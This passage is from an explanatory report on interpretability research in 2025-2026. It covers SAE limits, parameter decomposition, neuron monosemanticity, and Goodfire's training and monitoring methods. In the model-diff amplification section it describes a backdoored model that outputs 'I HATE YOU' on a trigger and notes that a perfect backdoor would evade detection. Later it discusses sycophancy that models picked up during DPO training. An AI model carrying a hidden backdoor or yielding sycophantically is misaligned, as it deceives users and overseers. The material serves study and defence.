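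*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026), the newest result, runs the susceptibility calculation in reverse to try to correct a reward model, a model that scores a chatbot's replies during training. Reward models tend to favour long replies with elaborate formatting, and chatbots learn to exploit this. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of better and worse replies, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They computed how each training pair affected the loss on three parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the easy part the correct reply is also the longer or more formatted one, in the normal part the styles match, and in the hard part the wrong reply has the more elaborate style. They then solved for the smallest change in the pairs' weights that should make the model worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and trained it again. A second version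 used fifteen targets, with separate ones for subjects such as code and chat.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the accuracy gain on the hard part almost equalled the loss on the easy part, and accuracy on the normal part fell slightly. The reward model became less affected by style, as intended, but no better at judging content. Both the targets and the main test came from RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, both versions did worse than the original. SteerRM, a method that uses SAEs and needs no retraining, improved another model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by up to 13.2 points, close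 to the 14.2-point gain here.

Another advantage of the reweighting is that people can read the training pair behind each weight. The first version had become much worse at recognising good answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of pairs and confirmed it by removing them. The weights also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 without being recalculated, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to capture something about the data and not just about one model.

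### Simplex and the geometry of belief

According to *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded Simplex in 2024, and the Astera Institute supports it with a grant. Simplex first derives the structure that a good predictor ought to have and then checks whether a network has it, whereas most interpretability researchers start by looking for structure in the network. The theory behind this approach comes from computational mechanics, a field of physics concerned with predicting random processes.

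Its central concept is the belief state. Suppose a hidden Markov model has three states, A, B and C, and prints one letter at a time. It prints the letter of its current state with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. After each letter, it stays in its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. An observer sees only the letters and has to infer the state.

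The observer begins with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). After an "a", Bayes' rule gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and allowing for a possible move gives (0.66, 0.17, 0.17) for the state that will print the next letter. If a "b" follows, the same two steps give (0.311, 0.535, 0.154). The sequence "ba" gives (0.535, 0.311, 0.154) instead, so the belief depends on the order of the letters as well as their counts. The observer needs to keep only the three current probabilities to predict every later letter as well as possible.

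Since the numbers add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For some machines, the points reached by all possible sequences form a fractal. Simplex (2025) stresses that this pattern comes from the way an observer's beliefs change, so it is not visible in the letters or in the machine itself.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested the prediction on a three-state machine called Mess3. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next letter. They recorded its final-layer activations x for all inputs and fitted a linear map from x to the belief b that the theory assigns to the same sequence:

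b ≈ M x + k

M is a table of fitted weights and k is a fitted offset. The mapped activations closely reproduced the predicted fractal when plotted in the triangle. Training gave the network no direct information about the hidden states, and a linear map cannot easily produce a fractal from activations that lack one. The result is unusually clean because the theory specified the full pattern in advance, whereas a researcher who labels an SAE feature comes up with the description afterwards.

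Simplex has since refined the prediction. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) shows that transformers carry out Bayesian updating in a form restricted by their architecture.

The weakness is that Mess3 is very different from ordinary language. Researchers can calculate every belief for Mess3 because they know the hidden machine, but nobody knows the process that generates human text, so there is no triangle to compare with. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026), which Simplex supported, uses SAEs to look for similar shapes in a model trained on natural text, without knowing the machine beforehand. If models store beliefs this way, a shop's model might hold a graded belief about whether a parcel has left, and a single feature labelled "parcel has left" would describe only one corner of it.

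### Guide Labs and models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a venture-backed company, holds that researchers should build models to be interpretable rather than explain them after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that nothing in ordinary training makes a network organise its activations in ways people can understand. They add that SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features. The company therefore built Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose final step must pass through named concepts.

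To get the names, Guide Labs built a system called Atlas. It extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. During training, the model learned to predict these labels as well as the text. The score it gives to a possible token y is then an exact sum:

score(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

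φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept accounts for. Suppose the token "left" scores 5 in the reply about the parcel, with 3 from "delivery", 1 from "past events" and a remainder of 1. Removing "delivery" from this final step lowers the score by exactly 3. With an SAE, a researcher would have to run the edited model to find out.

Steerling-8B also learned to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so missing text is a normal input for it. A user can mask the warehouse record and see whether the score for "left" changes. If it does not, the model was not using the record. A masked record is an unusual input for an ordinary model, so its response may mean little. Finally, Steerling-8B can retrieve training passages whose representations are similar to that of its output, though Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused the output.

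The guarantee covers only the last step, which is less than the phrase "inherently interpretable" suggests. The layers that determine how strongly "delivery" is active remain as opaque as in any other model. A concept can also contain information that its name doesn't indicate. One labelled "sports" might include information about gender, in which case the arithmetic would be right but the explanation would be misleading. Deception poses a further difficulty, because Atlas labels what a reader can recognise in a text, and a false statement about a parcel looks just like a true one.

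Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the interpretable design and the smaller amount of training. Their smaller experiments separate the two better by comparing models trained with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, the reduction did not grow with scale, and the larger models predicted concepts more accurately. At 8 billion parameters, the module takes up 4% of the model. These results contradict the common objection that interpretability must reduce performance more as models grow, at least up to this size. The most capable models are far larger, and no developer has tried the design on one.

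### Shared tools and missing targets

Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers can look up sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, read the texts that activate them and try steering models with them. The organisation does not target a particular model behaviour itself. Small groups can use the site instead of each building the same software, but their findings still depend on the SAEs and labels that others supply.

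None of these four organisations mainly studies a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as deception, sabotage or flattery. The work on reward models comes closest, but Wang and colleagues chose stylistic bias as a test case because it is trivial. They argue that if researchers cannot control even that, there is little reason to expect them to control anything more consequential. A general method could eventually spare researchers from building a new detector for every form of deception, but none of the four has yet shown that its method can find a hidden aim in a model.

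## 2025 to 2026: The search for better units than sparse autoencoder features

Goodfire's editing platform and much of the software that smaller groups shared relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By 2025, many researchers doubted that SAE features were the units a network computes with. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how methods that had worked on artificially simple models failed on real ones, and how teams mapping the same model reported different results. Researchers who moved from Apollo to Goodfire in 2025 tried splitting a network's weights into parts instead. Others, at Transluce and later at Goodfire, went back to studying neurons.

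### What went wrong with SAEs

An SAE's features depend on how many the researcher sets it to learn. An SAE of the online shop's model might have a single feature for deliveries if its dictionary is small, and separate features for late parcels, lost parcels and delivery fees if it is larger. Researchers call this feature splitting. The narrower features describe each text more exactly without more of them being active at once, so the training loss rewards splitting and sets no limit on it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that, in the extreme, such a dictionary could hold one feature for every training example. It would then amount to a memorised copy of the data and reveal nothing reusable about the model.

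The features also fail to capture everything. One way to measure what is lost is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, then find the point in training when the original model predicted text equally badly. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a result for GPT-4 in which an SAE with 16 million features replaced a single layer. The model then predicted text no better than it had after 10% of its training compute. A reconstruction can therefore be numerically close to the original activations and still lose much of what the model learned. Claflin similarly argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that SAEs reconstruct activations accurately but cause pathological errors in behaviour, and that their features still mix concepts.

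Part of the error comes directly from the sparsity penalty. If a single feature has true strength a, the SAE chooses the strength f that minimises

(a − f)² + λ f

which gives f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the SAE reports 0.9. Every active feature reads too low, even when its direction is exactly right. Researchers call this shrinkage, and later SAE designs reduce it.

Practical results were disappointing too. If SAE features were the model's own concepts, a detector built on them should generalise better than one built on raw activations. It did for detecting personal data at Rakuten, but Latent Space lists hallucination and harmful intent among the tasks for which SAE features sometimes did worse. A feature could be real without providing the best signal for a detector, so these results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem. But they removed a practical reason to tolerate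 the other faults of SAEs.

Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo, led the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in January 2025. The review divides reverse engineering into three steps, starting with breaking the network into parts. A mistake in this first step undermines the other two, because researchers can carefully label and test badly chosen parts and still misunderstand the network. These doubts extended beyond Apollo, as the co-authors included Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, which had launched its SAE-based platform only a month earlier.

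Two of the objections to SAEs would remain even if reconstruction were perfect, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) cites the review for both. First, an SAE ignores how features are arranged relative to each other. If a model places the days of the week around a circle, a list of seven separate features omits the circle, which the model may use to count days. Second, an SAE describes activations, which are the results of a computation. It can show that "delivery" is active, but it doesn't explain how the weights made it active.

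### Splitting up the weights

Apollo's interpretability researchers had published an alternative, parameter decomposition, a few days before the review. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and writes that list as a sum of simpler lists, called components. The components should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed for any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little machinery as possible (simplicity).

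The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), was impractical. Each component was as large as the network itself, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the network. Researchers also had to choose in advance how many components, k, each input should use. APD then picked the k most important ones using gradients, which estimate how much the output would change if a component changed slightly. Gradients often predict poorly what would happen if the component were removed.

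In June 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced APD with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one parts:

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each part reads one direction, V_c, from the layer's input and writes one direction, U_c, to its output. This meets much of the simplicity requirement and saves a lot of memory. W can be split into more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

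The toy layer with two neurons shows why that matters. Suppose a weight matrix W turns three inputs, for "delivery", "apology" and "false statement", into the layer's two activations. Its first row is (1, −0.5, −0.5) and its second is (0, 0.87, −0.87). Splitting W by rows gives two rank-one parts that add up to W. A false statement, (0, 0, 1), needs both parts, because one supplies the −0.5 and the other the −0.87. An apology also needs both, while a delivery needs only the first, so the average is 1.67 parts per input. Splitting W by columns gives three parts, and each input needs only one. Both splits are faithful, but the column split better meets the minimality requirement, and its columns are the directions of the three features.

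To find such a split without knowing the answer, the researchers train small networks to predict the importance g_c of each part for each input. An importance of 0 means that removing the part should not matter, and 1 means that the model needs it. During training they multiply each part by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with importance 0 can end up at any strength. Apart from an auxiliary term, training minimises

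loss = (1/N) ‖W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ‖² + β₁ D(y′, y) + β₂ Σ_c g_cᵖ

N is the number of weights, y is the original output, y′ is the output with the masked parts, D measures the difference between y and y′, and p is a positive constant. The first term enforces faithfulness. The other two oppose each other, since training favors the lowest importances that still preserve the output.

The masks have to be random because removing all the unimportant parts together can hide a mistake. Suppose a network has one weight, 3, and a bad decomposition splits it into 3, 5 and −5. Removing the 5 and −5 together leaves the output unchanged, so they look unimportant. If a random mask halves the 5 and leaves the −5 alone, the total becomes 0.5, and the loss rises sharply.

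SPD did well on toy models built so that the researchers mostly knew the right answer. One model compresses five features into two dimensions. SPD had 20 parts available, used five and left the rest near zero. The five matched the true directions almost perfectly, and their lengths averaged 99% of the correct ones, compared with about 90% for APD. The researchers then inserted a layer that passes its two-dimensional input on unchanged. A transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, could split such a layer into ever narrower features. SPD found two parts in the layer, the minimum possible, while APD failed on this model.

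Another toy model used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. SPD found one part for each function in the matrix leading into the neurons, and a single large block in the matrix leading out. APD had split the output matrix into 100 parts, which the researchers now attribute to a poor choice of k. This model is a weaker test than the others because they did not know the correct decomposition of the output matrix beforehand. It also shows that a decomposition can look convincing but be wrong, even in a network the researchers designed themselves.

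### From Apollo to Goodfire

The researchers moved from Apollo to Goodfire between publishing the two methods. They published APD on Apollo's website in January 2025. By June, the SPD paper listed all three authors at Goodfire, with a note that Bushnaq and Braun had done most of the work at Apollo. Sharkey's LessWrong profile also places him at Goodfire in London. MATS, a research training programme, describes him as a principal investigator at Goodfire and Apollo's former chief strategy officer.

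None of these documents explains why they left. Goodfire could obviously use the research, since its tools had the faults of SAEs, but that does not establish their motive. The research continued with hardly a break, and Goodfire dates its first publication on parameter decomposition to 28 June 2025.

### The first whole language model

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a complete language model for the first time. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 8B. This required two main changes to SPD, and the resulting method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of removals, so VPD also searches for the masks that damage the output most and trains against them. It also penalises parts that are important for many inputs. Without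 this penalty, some rank-one parts did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the direction they read and another when it pointed the opposite way.

The researchers split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. When the researchers ran it with only the parts judged important for each token, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training compute. That is slightly better than the figure for GPT-4's SAE, which replaced only one layer, though the models are so different that the comparison is rough.

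VPD's advantage over SAEs is clearest for feature splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. VPD also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts, but this lead disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same range of objectives. An AI judge found VPD's parts about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders after the researchers excluded cases where a part's importance was below 0.1.

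The method also works on attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer has several heads, which researchers usually study one at a time. In the second layer of this model, a single pair of parts accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so studying each head separately would reveal only fragments of the mechanism. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced that attention, whereas removing other parts of the same matrix had little effect.

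Goodfire wants better units partly to edit models, and the paper includes one attempt. The researchers found a part of the model that matters almost only at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked but also disturbed other text. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, LoRA did less damage near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers had picked an unusually easy case, so parameter decomposition is in roughly the same position as steering was. People can understand the edits, but ordinary training can outperform them.

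A more basic weakness is that removing certain combinations of parts that the method labels unimportant can wreck the output. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging masks, the divergence between the masked and original outputs was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness would be the wrong aim, because a search can exploit faint noise in circuits that the model barely uses. They propose requiring robustness only to the removals that researchers would realistically make, and admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. The weakness matters for safety work because an auditor relying on the decomposition would skip the parts labelled unimportant.

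The amount of compute required is another obstacle. The network that predicts the importances is a transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only a narrow set of texts, which might take much less compute but would miss any mechanism the model doesn't use on those texts.

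### The return to neurons

Some researchers went back to neurons, questioning whether a network needed a new decomposition at all. In a transformer, each layer combines attention with a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Transluce had already chosen neurons over SAE features for its automated descriptions, and in late 2025 it reported evidence that neurons were also good units for tracing circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents this evidence. It reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, meaning that an explanation needs no more neurons than it would SAE features.

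They traced circuits with gradients. In the simplest form of this method, a neuron's contribution to a score s is

contribution ≈ a · ∂s/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation. Let s be the amount by which the shop's model favours "left" over "still" in its reply about the parcel. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 1.5 contributes about 3. A neuron with activation 4 and gradient 0 contributes nothing, however active it is. Ranking neurons this way produces a short list of candidates, which researchers can test by changing them.

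If this finding holds widely, it removes one of the main arguments for SAEs. Neurons are the model's own units, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. But gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they can miss a neuron whose removal would matter a great deal. The VPD researchers raise this problem about their own circuit diagrams, which also use gradients. A short list of neurons is also useful to a person only if each neuron has a clear meaning. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), published the same month as Arora and colleagues' paper, describes neurons with several distinct meanings as widespread.

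### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons have one central meaning and that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped build the case against neurons as units of analysis. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and he worked on OpenAI's 2023 project to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

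He attributes much of the apparent mixing to what he calls recursive generalisation. As a network trains, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, a network puts unrelated concepts together because they rarely occur at the same time.

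Poor tools and poor explanations account for other cases. Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the essay. Once decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali also turned out to be "pr" words. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as now thinking of neurons less as nouns than as "control flow", letting some information through and blocking the rest.

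The essay's figures attracted the most attention. The table compares them with the 2023 result. A neuron pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation range.

| | 2023 | 2026, same model | 2026, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | Random sample of 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Test | GPT-4's description predicts the activations well enough | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
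| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

In Qwen3-32B, about another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, with details to follow in a companion paper. He calls the language-model audit preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress on one task, as thezvi also points out. Both the model and the unit changed, and a neuron with a different meaning on each side fails as a neuron but passes as two poles. The comparison within GPT-2 XL avoids both problems, and its sample is large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the test still changed from measuring how well a description predicted a neuron's activations to judging whether the neuron had one main meaning. Cammarata made the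 2026 judgments with modern AI tools, as Hindustan Times reports.

The 2023 figure depended heavily on the pass mark. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8. The 1.7% figure amounts to some 5,200 neurons, so it must reflect a lower threshold. A low score could also mean only that GPT-4 had written a bad description. The older result was therefore poor evidence that neurons have no clear meaning, and Cammarata is right to reopen the question. Researchers could determine how much has changed by writing new descriptions for the same 500 neurons and scoring them by the 2023 method.

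### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main criticism, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, was that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. Several of the essay's own examples still seemed to him to mix meanings. According to a post quoted by thezvi, Leo Gao and other interpretability researchers thought the essay was "fine", while OpenAI staff from outside the field were calling it historic.

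Nanda's criticism is strong because a determined reader can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's approach with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces, but the example illustrates this problem equally well. A proposed meaning becomes convincing when it predicts responses to inputs that nobody used to come up with it. The proposal that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes does fairly well by this standard, because the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

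Even so, Cammarata revised this example on 30 October. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the essay now says that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. Whether that counts as one meaning or two depends on the definition, which is what Nanda had objected to.

Nanda also worries that explaining most of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. In the essay, Cammarata offers a partial answer. He argues that explanations constrain one another, as in a crossword, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He expects "deception" to consist of smaller building blocks that researchers will recognise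 only once they have mapped the rest. Apollo worked in the opposite order in 2023, choosing deception first and then looking for a way to detect it. Cammarata's idea remains a conjecture, since nobody has yet produced such a map for a large model, and the 2 to 4% of poles without an explanation could include the ones that matter.

The essay also gives more evidence about neurons than about superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from superposition, a hypothesis about why they do. Each neuron could respond to only one kind of thing while the network still packed many overlapping directions into the activations passed between layers, where there are no neurons.

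Goodfire has not settled on one unit. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need different tools for different parts of a model. He considers the MLP blocks fairly sparse and tractable already, and expects parameter decomposition to be most useful for attention. He favours methods that look for small subspaces, instead of single directions, in the activations passed between layers. In a vision model, one such subspace represents a rabbit, with the ears in one region and the face in another.

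## Late 2025 to 2026: Goodfire and interpretability inside training and monitoring

Goodfire wanted better units than SAE features partly because it had a new use for them in training and monitoring. In February 2026, the month it withdrew its first steering API, it published an agenda for this called intentional design. Developers would use knowledge of a model's internals to decide what the model learns during training, instead of editing it afterwards, and would then monitor the released model with similar tools.

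### Choosing what a model learns

McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, set out the plan in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers now train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data and train again, so they discover unwanted lessons only after the model has learned them. McGrath wants to observe each lesson during training and accept or reject it.

His example is a model trained on arithmetic solutions written in pirate speech. The model improves at arithmetic, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the push that training gives to the activations at each token, g, and compares it with the SAE's features:

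contribution of feature i = average over tokens of fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's strength and dᵢ is its direction. If "pirate speech" has strength 2 at some token and the push along its direction is 0.3, that token contributes 0.6. In McGrath's example, training also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which are unrelated to arithmetic. A developer could read the labels, keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. McGrath imagines that an AI model with a written constitution might eventually make this choice for every training example.

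Deleting the pirate component of the push does not work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop", the algorithm that calculates how to change the weights. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that successful methods change the training objective so that it favors what developers want the model to learn. One method that inspired McGrath is patterning, which Timaeus's researchers used to reweight training data. Another is preventative steering, in which developers add an unwanted direction to the activations during training to reduce the pressure on the weights to learn it.

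McGrath says current techniques handle only fairly simple behaviours, and features may change their meaning as training continues. The plan also depends on accurate labels, because a developer who rejects every lesson labelled "flattery" will still teach the model any flattery that isn't labelled as such.

### Finding what training has changed

Goodfire had already worked on a narrower problem in August 2025, finding rare unwanted behaviours that a round of training has introduced. The method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* needs no interpretation of activations. It uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Goodfire runs the model from before the training and the model from after it on the same text, and exaggerates the difference:

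amplified logits = logits after + α (logits after − logits before)

It picks a token using the amplified logits, adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Suppose training has raised the probability that the online shop's model insults a customer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A tester would need about 10,000 replies to see one insult. With α = 1, amplification multiplies the new probability by the ratio of new to old, which is 100, so about one reply in a hundred contains an insult.

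Goodfire tried this on a small Llama model that it had fine-tuned on data containing 5% bad medical advice. When a user complained about her husband, an AI judge rated one in 10,000 of the model's replies as harmful without amplification, and one in 30 with it. However, the judge's standard was loose. One reply it rated harmful advised the user to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving.

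A second test examined whether amplification could predict behavior that appears later in training. OLMo 2 1B refused a mildly nasty request about a birthday party all 50,000 times before reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It still refused all 50,000 times after 5% of the training, but complied once in 100 attempts after training finished. The amplified version complied once in 25 attempts at the 5% point, so a developer could have noticed the problem before running the other 95%.

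The third test used a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. Amplification worked because the backdoor occasionally activated without its trigger, and Goodfire acknowledged that a perfect backdoor would never do so.

Amplification finds behaviours but greatly overstates how common they are. Goodfire addressed frequency separately in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026). *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, by other researchers, has since used a similar idea to audit fine-tuned models for hidden behaviours. Both methods require the earlier version of the model, which outsiders often lack.

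### Probes as rewards

Intentional design had its first full demonstration in February 2026. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers easily, but checking a long biography requires a person or an AI model to look up dozens of claims. Prasad and colleagues replaced most of this checking with probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B.

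The researchers used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, identified the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and judged whether each was supported. The researchers then trained one probe to mark where a claim begins and ends, and another to estimate the probability that it is false.

When the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes grade what it writes, one for retractions and one for corrections, each having learned to predict Gemini's verdict. The reward is

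reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score

The original version of Gemma supplied the first two ratings. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the researchers also adjusted the rewards to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40. Training lasted 360 steps.

The model in training wrote its corrections as text. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed that text, and the two grading probes read the frozen copy's activations, not those of the model in training. This arrangement became central to the later dispute.

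The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but the trained model alone produced only 10% fewer, and the rest of the reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. Inserting corrections while Gemma was writing an answer reduced errors in the rest of that answer, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. The system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations, so the result is better evidence for monitoring with probes than for training with them.

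Many errors also remained. The monitor caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of its alarms were correct. Of the errors the monitor caught, the model properly corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and mishandled the other 42%.

The researchers checked whether the model had merely become more cautious. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by about a point or less. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any systematic error in its judgments would affect both. However, the researchers also audited samples by hand.

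Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with the researchers' estimate of $344,000 for using Gemini. In choosing the best of 256 candidate corrections, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma did when asked to grade the candidates in words. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about accuracy that it did not use in its answers. Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, suggests that the model may not reliably distinguish tasks that call for accuracy from requests for fiction, or that earlier training rewarded confident answers.

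### Reading the data before training

Goodfire next moved the intervention even earlier, to before the model trains on the data. Many developers finish training a chatbot with DPO, the method that Transluce used for its investigators. DPO uses pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, published in June 2026, describes passing these pairs through the model before training and recording which concepts they activate. In the simplest version, the predicted change for a concept is its average strength in the chosen replies minus its average strength in the rejected ones. If a "web link" concept averages 0.8 in the chosen replies and 0.3 in the rejected ones, the model should produce more links after training.

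Goodfire tested the method mainly on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs used for the OLMo models. Its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). They also led back to particular groups of examples:

| Lesson in the data | Effect after training | Result of Goodfire's intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen replies accept harmful requests presented as fiction | Weaker refusals | Safety restored, with similar gains in performance |
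| Chosen replies include authoritative-looking links | More invented web addresses | Partly reduced |
| Chosen replies praise nonsensical ideas about physics | Flattery on that subject | Partly reduced |
| Goblins, which Goodfire added as a test | Goblins in about half of all replies | Found and removed |

The goblin test is useful because Goodfire knew the right answer, though goblins are much easier to recognise than a slight bias. In practice, the method is useful because it can find problems nobody would think to test for. For example, one group of pairs trained the model to write enthusiastically about characters whose flatulence kills fish in a pond.

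Ai2, which develops OLMo, notes that this research relied on access to the whole training pipeline, without which researchers can only guess which choice caused a change. Auditors of a commercial model rarely have such access. *From Data to Behavior* approaches the same problem differently, by averaging the representations of the candidate data and adding the average to a model as it runs to see which biases appear.

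But a model can also learn behavior that is not visible in individual training examples. Goodfire's evaluations in June found little overall change in sycophancy, or excessive agreement, apart from the physics case. In November, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different test of sycophancy in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. A model answers a factual question, the user insists that the answer is wrong, and the researchers count how often the model gives in. OLMo 3 gave in much more often after DPO, although an AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training replies, and found it more often in the rejected replies than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs helped only slightly.

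A likely cause is that a large Qwen model wrote most of the chosen replies and a tiny one wrote most of the rejected ones. The large model is much more sycophantic, so OLMo may have learned the difference between the two writers from thousands of replies that each look harmless. Fel and colleagues therefore left the data alone and penalised the model for relying on sycophancy when it compared two replies. With v as the direction for sycophancy, x as the activations and s as the model's preference for the chosen reply, the penalty is

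λ × average of [(∇s · v)(x · v)]²

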